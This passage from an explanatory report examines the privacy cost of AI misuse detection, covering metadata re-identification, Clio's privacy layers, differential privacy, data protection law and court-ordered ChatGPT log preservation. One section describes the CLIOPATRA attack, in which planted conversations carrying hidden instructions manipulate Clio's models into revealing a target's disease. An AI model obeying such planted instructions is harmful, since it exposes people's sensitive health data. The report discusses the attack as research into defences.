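The user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. The reports may be exaggerated, but OpenAI found signs of several of the activities they described. OpenAI identified one ChatGPT account from its own logs. Even a perfect detector at OpenAI could not have found the work the operators did with models on their own machines.

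## Measuring and limiting the privacy cost

Most ways of catching more misuse require a provider to keep more records about honest customers, compare those records more widely, or read more of the customers' conversations. Measures based on the traces people leave behind also give those people no chance to refuse. Unlike a physical trace such as a worn floor tile, an access record may identify the person who left it.

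### What metadata gives away

A provider could try to avoid this loss of privacy by discarding the text of conversations and keeping only metadata. Experiments on other kinds of metadata suggest that this protects people less than they might expect.

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records contained no names or card numbers. The researchers picked a few of a person's purchases at random and checked whether anyone else had paid in the same shops on the same days. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing roughly how much each purchase cost raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average.

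To identify the person behind one of these records, someone would still have to learn about the four purchases from another source, such as receipts or social media posts. An AI provider's billing record is less revealing than a shopping history because it may contain only the same single charge each month. But the access record contains many distinctive times. Suppose an employee knows four minutes when a colleague used a model, and one account in 50 is active in any given minute. If the minutes are independent, a stranger's account has a 1 in 6.25 million chance of matching all four. In a log of a million unnamed accounts, the colleague's would probably be the only match.

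Metadata can also reveal sensitive facts about people. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from 823 volunteers. The records included phone numbers, times and lengths, but not what was said or written. The researchers inferred that one volunteer had an irregular heartbeat because the person had spoken to a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. They inferred that another owned a semi-automatic rifle because the person had called a gun dealer and a gun manufacturer. They confirmed both inferences from public sources.

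The size and timing of a model's answer can reveal its subject, even without the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested what someone watching an encrypted chatbot connection could learn from only the size and timing of the pieces in which an answer arrives. They asked 28 models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two apart. They projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, the software would catch 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations on many of the models without raising any false alarms.

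That result concerns an eavesdropper who had already trained on the subject. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to disguise the sizes. A usage log with only the total length of each answer would reveal much less, but a provider that records finer timings, perhaps to detect automation, may be keeping some evidence of what people discussed.

### Clio's four privacy layers

Anthropic designed Clio, its system for sorting conversations by subject, so that analysts could study the text without reading it. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection:

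1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out names, places and other private details.
2. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that writes a title and summary for each cluster has instructions to leave out private details too.
4. Another model reads the finished summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

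They count information as private if it could identify a single person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (contains nothing identifying). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first layer, that share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and none scored 3 or below.

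The auditor was also a model, so it could miss the same private details as the models whose work it checked. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Tamkin and colleagues had made the examples with private details by inserting fictional ones into real summaries. Details left in by accident may be subtler. A count of zero leaks also leaves the true rate uncertain. If the conversations had formed 250 clusters, for example, that count would be consistent with leaks in up to about 1.2% of them.

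### What changes in the safety runs

The audit does not cover how Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse. For safety runs, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and the final check of the summaries, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio".

Anthropic explains that it has to identify accounts before it can act against them. A minimum cluster size that protects a small group of patients would also protect a small group of fraudsters. An analyst might start from a cluster such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", an example from Tamkin and colleagues, and then examine the accounts behind it.

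Besides its 2024 rule against automatic bans, Anthropic limits the harm by letting only a small number of authorised staff see the results. They review flagged conversations in a secure environment. The company excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location. Tamkin and colleagues also consulted civil liberties groups, whose concerns included government access to the data.

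Anthropic imposes these safeguards on itself, and outsiders have not tested them as they have tested the research version. Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit in 2026 but limited it to data for outside researchers, leaving out its internal use of the tool. Errors can also expose honest people's private text, such as the résumés that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged.

Many operators run few accounts, which is a strong reason to drop the minimum size. There is less reason to drop the final check, because an analyst could first see summaries without identifying details and open the accounts only after recording why a cluster needed investigation. An outside auditor could then check those reasons against the log of who opened which accounts.

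Research and enforcement also overlap a little. When a research run turns up violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Those results do not identify accounts, but the team can use them to decide what to look for in a safety run.

### Minimum group sizes and random noise

A minimum group size is a simple rule for releasing statistics:

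release the count n only if n ≥ k

If k is 1,000, no released group has fewer than 1,000 accounts. This would hide the 273 accounts in Zhipu's distillation campaign.

People can sometimes work out hidden numbers from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Comparing two releases can have the same effect. If a group grows from 1,000 accounts to 1,001 overnight, anyone who knows who joined that night learns which group that person is in.

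Differential privacy deals with this by limiting how much any one record can affect the released result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ by a single record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

P[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) is in E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become because of one record, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. For a simple count, a provider can meet the definition with δ = 0 by adding random noise:

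released count = true count + noise of scale 1/ε

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero. At ε = 1, the noise changes the count by at most 3 about 95% of the time, so the 273 accounts would usually appear as a count between 270 and 276.

The same noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular account is in the group. Any given released count is at most about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely with the account as without it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the account was in the group could become at most 73% sure. If that is too much, the provider can set ε to 0.1, which lowers the maximum to 52.5%. The released count would then usually fall between 243 and 303, which is still clear evidence of a large group.

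Noise alone is not enough when software invents the categories, as Clio does. If a category about one rare disease appears at all, it may expose the only person who mentioned it. The provider can fix this by adding a small minimum, m, to the noisy count. A category containing one account then gets through with a probability of

½ × e^(−ε(m − 1))

With ε = 1 and m = 15, that is about 1 in 2.4 million. The two approaches compare as follows:

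| True number of accounts | Minimum of 1,000 | Noise at ε = 1, minimum of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden, except about 1 time in 2.4 million |
| 273 | Hidden | Usually 270–276 |
| 5,380 | 5,380 | Usually 5,377–5,383 |

### Misuse that private statistics can reveal

A noisy count can reveal a group of 273 accounts because the method treats each account as a separate person. To give the same protection to one person with 273 accounts, the provider would have to raise the scale of the noise to 273, which would hide the group. Treating accounts as separate people also weakens the protection for an honest customer with two accounts, for whom the factor of 2.7 becomes 7.4 (e²).

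Each additional statistic released weakens privacy. If a provider releases a count every day for 30 days at ε = 1, the total can reach 30, which gives very little protection to an account that stays in the group all month. To keep the total at 1, the provider can release each day's count at ε = 1/30, with noise of scale 30. The 273 accounts could then appear as anything from about 183 to 363. The noise would often exceed 50, so it could easily hide a group of that size.

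Differentially private statistics are suited to detecting misuse that many accounts have in common. They could show that hundreds of accounts send the same unusual instruction, that a new way of getting round the safety rules is spreading, or that spam doubled after a model's release. They can't reveal a single stolen key, the chikungunya grant application, or the banned account in Tumbler Ridge, because a method that reacted strongly to one account would not be differentially private.

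A noisy count doesn't show which accounts to ban, so staff still have to open ordinary records to find them. But the provider can use the count to decide when staff may open those records. For example, it could block access to the records of accounts that match a pattern until the noisy count for that pattern passed 50. Investigators would need a separate way to get access when a danger involves only one person.

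### Differentially private summaries and attacks on Clio

Urania applies differential privacy to a system much like Clio. It first groups conversations with a private version of Clio's clustering algorithm. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any that fall below a minimum. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model writes the summary using only the most common keywords, with no access to the conversations.

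Liu and colleagues prove that the total ε is at most the sum of three parts:

ε total = ε for clustering + ε for cluster sizes + ε for keywords

The proof holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, because noise has already been added to the only private information that reaches the last step. Clio has no such guarantee because it depends on models following an instruction to leave out names.

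Urania protects each conversation separately, so somebody with 50 conversations on the same illness gets much less protection than somebody with one. Its keywords also limit what it can report. Two of the lists had about 200 entries, and a new kind of fraud might not match any of them. Liu and colleagues describe ways to add new terms privately, but enough people have to use a term before it can appear.

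A recent attack on Clio shows why a guarantee might matter. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. To do this, the attacker planted conversations that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. Adding 49 planted conversations to the target's own would meet a minimum cluster size of 50. The attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when Clio analysed 100,000 conversations. Kairouz had also worked on Urania.

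Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its live system. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, takes a random sample of a huge amount of traffic, and has people review the summaries. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 for 49 to be chosen, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen.

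Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance, and that operators already send millions of requests. Resellers and distillation campaigns support the second point. But sending more requests doesn't make a particular target more likely to be sampled, so the attack looks more dangerous for systems that analyse every conversation.

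The 2026 audit supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify people from summaries it had prepared for three outside research groups, covering roughly 750,000 conversations. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will make outside researchers less likely to see small operations like the 273 accounts. This matters little for enforcement, but it could make published research understate misuse.

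### European and American law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to reuse it for incompatible purposes. A provider that keeps network addresses to detect stolen keys can't simply start using them for advertising. It also needs a legal basis for each use. For misuse detection this is often "legitimate interests", which applies when the company has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and people's own interests do not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of such interests.

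The second condition is easier to meet if the provider works in stages, reading prompts only when other records are not enough. If a new location and a jump in volume are enough to show that somebody has stolen a key, the provider will struggle to argue that it had to read the prompts. Prompts can also contain sensitive data, because people tell chatbots about their health, religion and sex lives. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone does not justify processing it. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which could include a ban that cuts somebody off from their work.

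Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic's appendix cites three tests for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data must not single out one person, be linkable to information about them held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about them. Research summaries may pass, but results that can be traced to an account fail the first test.

American constitutional law gives less protection to records that people hand to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialled. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for detailed phone-location records, for which police generally need a warrant. A provider's billing records closely resemble the bank records in *Miller*, but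 a log of every connection somebody makes is more like the location records in *Carpenter*.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection. Police usually need a search warrant for the content of communications, but they can get basic subscriber information with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. That information includes a name, session times, network addresses and the means of payment. Providers rely on these records to link accounts, and the studies of payments and phone calls suggest they deserve more protection than the Act gives them.

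### Requests from the police

OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process before it gives a government data about its users, unless it believes that somebody faces death or serious injury. Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in 18 months:

| Type of request to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content records | 57 | 224 | 620 |
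| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests, but for only one of the ten emergency requests. The disclosures covered fewer than 400 accounts. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same period, and provided data for both content requests and 7 of the 20 non-content requests. It also received 7 requests to preserve data on 29 accounts while the requesting agency obtained a warrant or other legal order.

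Anthropic and OpenAI both try to tell users when someone requests their data. Anthropic makes exceptions in emergencies and where the law forbids notice. OpenAI (2026) promises that, "where legally possible and appropriate", it will notify users before it answers a civil subpoena.

These totals leave out data that a provider volunteers. OpenAI's staff made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, compared with the 28 emergency requests it received in the previous six months. For users worried about the police reading a conversation about violence, the provider's own monitoring may matter more than outside requests.

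### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Civil lawsuits can reach far more conversations than the police do. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles and reproducing them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats and API output.

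An order of October 9, 2025 ended that duty for new conversations as of September 26, according to TechRound. But OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and data from accounts the Times had flagged, as Willison (2025) noted in a later post.

The parties then fought over how many conversations the publishers could examine. The Times had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant conversations instead. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected that proposal and the company's privacy objection. Data Privacy and Security Insider dates his ruling to January 5, 2026.

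The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI removed identifying details first. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

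OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. Its expert found 24 outputs that copied articles word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in keeping both figures small. The publishers also had a reason to distrust a search run by OpenAI. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly deleting logs and hiding that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

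The case continues. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November. Users who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 had no say in this copyright dispute between two companies. A provider deciding how long to keep logs for misuse detection has to consider that a court may later open them for an unrelated purpose.

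### Who bears the cost

Honest customers bear most of the loss of privacy from misuse detection. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a detector flagged 90 offenders and about 5,000 honest customers. If reviewers read 20 conversations from each flagged account, they would read about 100,000 from honest customers. If 10% of those contained identifying details, as in Clio's audit, reviewers would see about 10,000 such conversations, or about 111 for each offender found.

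A second, independent signal would cut the number of honest accounts that reviewers open from 5,000 to 25, and the number of identifying conversations in those accounts from 10,000 to 50. Better precision therefore protects privacy and saves reviewers time. A provider could publish the number of honest accounts its staff opened for each confirmed case of misuse. Anthropic reports how many bans it reversed on appeal, but that total would not include people whom a reviewer cleared after reading their conversations.

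Some of the privacy loss falls on people who have never used the model. A manager may paste in an employee's sick note, or a daughter may ask about her father's drinking. The employee and the father never accepted the provider's terms and probably don't know that the text exists. They can't choose a provider with zero retention, delete the conversation or appeal against a reviewer's mistake. If an investigator copies the conversation into a case file, it may remain there after the user's own copy is deleted.

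Monitoring sometimes protects third parties too, such as the woman in Florida whose former boyfriend told ChatGPT he would kill her. But most people who appear in somebody else's prompts face no such threat, so a provider should hide their names from reviewers until the reviewers need to know who they are to decide a case.

A survey that people agree to answer distributes the loss of privacy more fairly. Participants know who is asking and why, and they can skip a question or stop. They may still mention other people, and a survey can also be combined with observation of what participants do. When Anthropic interviews users, for example, it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and it may share interview data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices participants make during the session.

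Where a list experiment can measure common rule-breaking, the provider does not need to read anyone's conversations and can keep its logs for finding the operators.
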